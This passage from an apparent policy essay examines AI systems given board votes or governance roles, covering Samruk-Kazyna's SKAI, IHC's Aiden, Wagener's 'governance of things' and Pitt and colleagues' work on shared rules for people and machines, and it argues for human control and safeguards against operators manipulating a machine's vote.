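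Human directors can lose their independence in the same way if they all consult one system before a meeting. Samruk-Kazyna's *Artificial Intelligence as a Strategic Tool* describes a plan to extend the SKAI Assistant platform to the fund's companies from 2026, with a target of taking up to 70 per cent of decisions with AI support within two years. One mistake in the platform could then affect many companies whose boards have only human members.

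The calculation doesn't apply to questions without a right answer, such as whether a state fund should favour jobs or profits. On those questions, the public needs to know whose preferences the machine's vote expresses.

### Changing a member between votes

A machine's makers can effectively replace it overnight with a different system under the same name, which nobody can do with a human director. IHC named G42 as the developer of its board observer, Aiden, but a year later IHC (2025) credited the work entirely to another company, aleria, while Aiden kept its name and seat.

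Whoever can update a machine that votes on a board can influence its vote. Suppose SKAI opposes the sale of a railway. A technician with no seat on the board then edits its instructions to give more weight to the government's privatisation plans, and this leads SKAI to vote for the sale. An operator may not need an update to influence the vote, because a model can answer the same question differently when asked again. They could run it three times and submit the answer they prefer.

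A board could prevent most of this with a few rules. Kazakh law normally requires directors to receive their papers at least seven days before a meeting. The board could freeze the machine's software for the same period, fix the wording of the question in advance, accept only the first answer and record which version gave it. If an urgent security fix can't wait, the board could vote without the machine. Replacing the underlying model should require a new election, much as changing a medical device beyond its approved plan requires a new submission to the FDA.

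Even with these rules, it is hard to see what SKAI's vote adds. Nurlan Zhakupov, who runs the fund, described its appointment as the moment when technology and people start "to make decisions together". SKAI might openly predict that a project favoured by the prime minister, who chairs the board, will lose money. But the fund could get that benefit by publishing SKAI's recommendation before the directors vote. Any who disagreed would then have to explain why, and nobody would have to ask whether a machine's vote was legal.

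### Wagener's "governance of things"

Wagener considers what would happen if a whole state worked like a DAO. Citizens would vote on goals and general limits. AI would work out the most reasonable way to reach those goals, and smart contracts would carry out the result without politicians in between. He cites a 2019 survey in which a quarter of Europeans said they would rather have AI than politicians make political decisions.

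Supporters of such a state expect it to be efficient and to treat similar cases alike. They also think it would make corruption impossible, because no official could bend the rules for a friend. This claim is too strong, since somebody could still bribe the people who write the software or supply its data.

Wagener is sceptical. Fixed rules can draw their legitimacy from the vote that adopted them, but a learning system keeps changing how it decides after the vote. Its goals also have to be expressed as numbers, while their effects on people are partly qualitative. A program can find the budget that best meets a target, but he argues that it can't legitimately decide whether that budget serves the common good.

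His phrase "governance of things" refers to the mixture of people and code that already makes many public decisions. Developers shape the algorithm, the algorithm learns from data that people choose, and officials act on the result. He concludes that people must govern these systems if the systems are to have a role in government.

He goes too far in claiming that an algorithm can never grasp the qualitative effects of a policy. Today's language models can generate detailed descriptions of how a benefit cut would affect a family. His argument still holds, because it depends more on permission than on capability. Even a perfect understanding of hardship would not give a model a mandate from the voters to decide who should bear it.

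People can lose power in practice while formally keeping it, as the middle level of Wagener's scale shows. At that level, a system carries out tasks under preset conditions and a person has the final say, but must usually document and justify any departure from the system's recommendation. This makes disagreeing harder than agreeing, because it requires paperwork and may bring blame. An office could correct this by sometimes asking officials to justify agreement as well.

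### People and machines under shared rules

*Self-governing systems* (Pitt, Mertzani and Ober, 2025) starts with smaller groups, such as the users of a shared office. An energy-saving agent would turn off the lights and heating, but the people who work there want to see and stay warm. No outside authority settles the dispute, so the group needs rules that its members have agreed on and can change.

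They argue that an AI system can be an agent in such a group without being a person, and that as long as it isn't one, human values take priority over any values it has. One of their reasons is that the threat of a penalty, such as termination for breaking a rule, doesn't affect a program as it would a person.

People's consent to the rules must be informed, meaningful and revocable, so the office workers should know what the agent may do, have a real part in the arrangement and be able to leave it. The group also needs limits on changing its own rules, because unlimited changes tend to produce contradictions. For example, a majority could abolish the rule that lets a later majority change anything. Pitt and colleagues also warn that a few members may gradually take control, as often happens in organisations that began democratically.

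They leave open whether AI could one day become a person and a citizen, and mention that the law already treats companies as persons. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a company has assets that a court can seize and human directors whom it can punish. A program with neither would get a company's rights without a way to be held accountable for what it did.

Giving priority to human values also resolves fewer disputes than it seems to. In the office, the energy agent has no interest in the heating bill, but the landlord who installed it may. If so, a dispute between the workers and the agent is really between tenants and their landlord, with human values on both sides. Pitt and colleagues recognise this danger when they ask whether an AI system serves the people inside the group or acts for somebody outside it. The office workers would need to know this before giving the agent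 a vote, and if it acted for the landlord, they might reasonably ask the landlord to take part directly instead.
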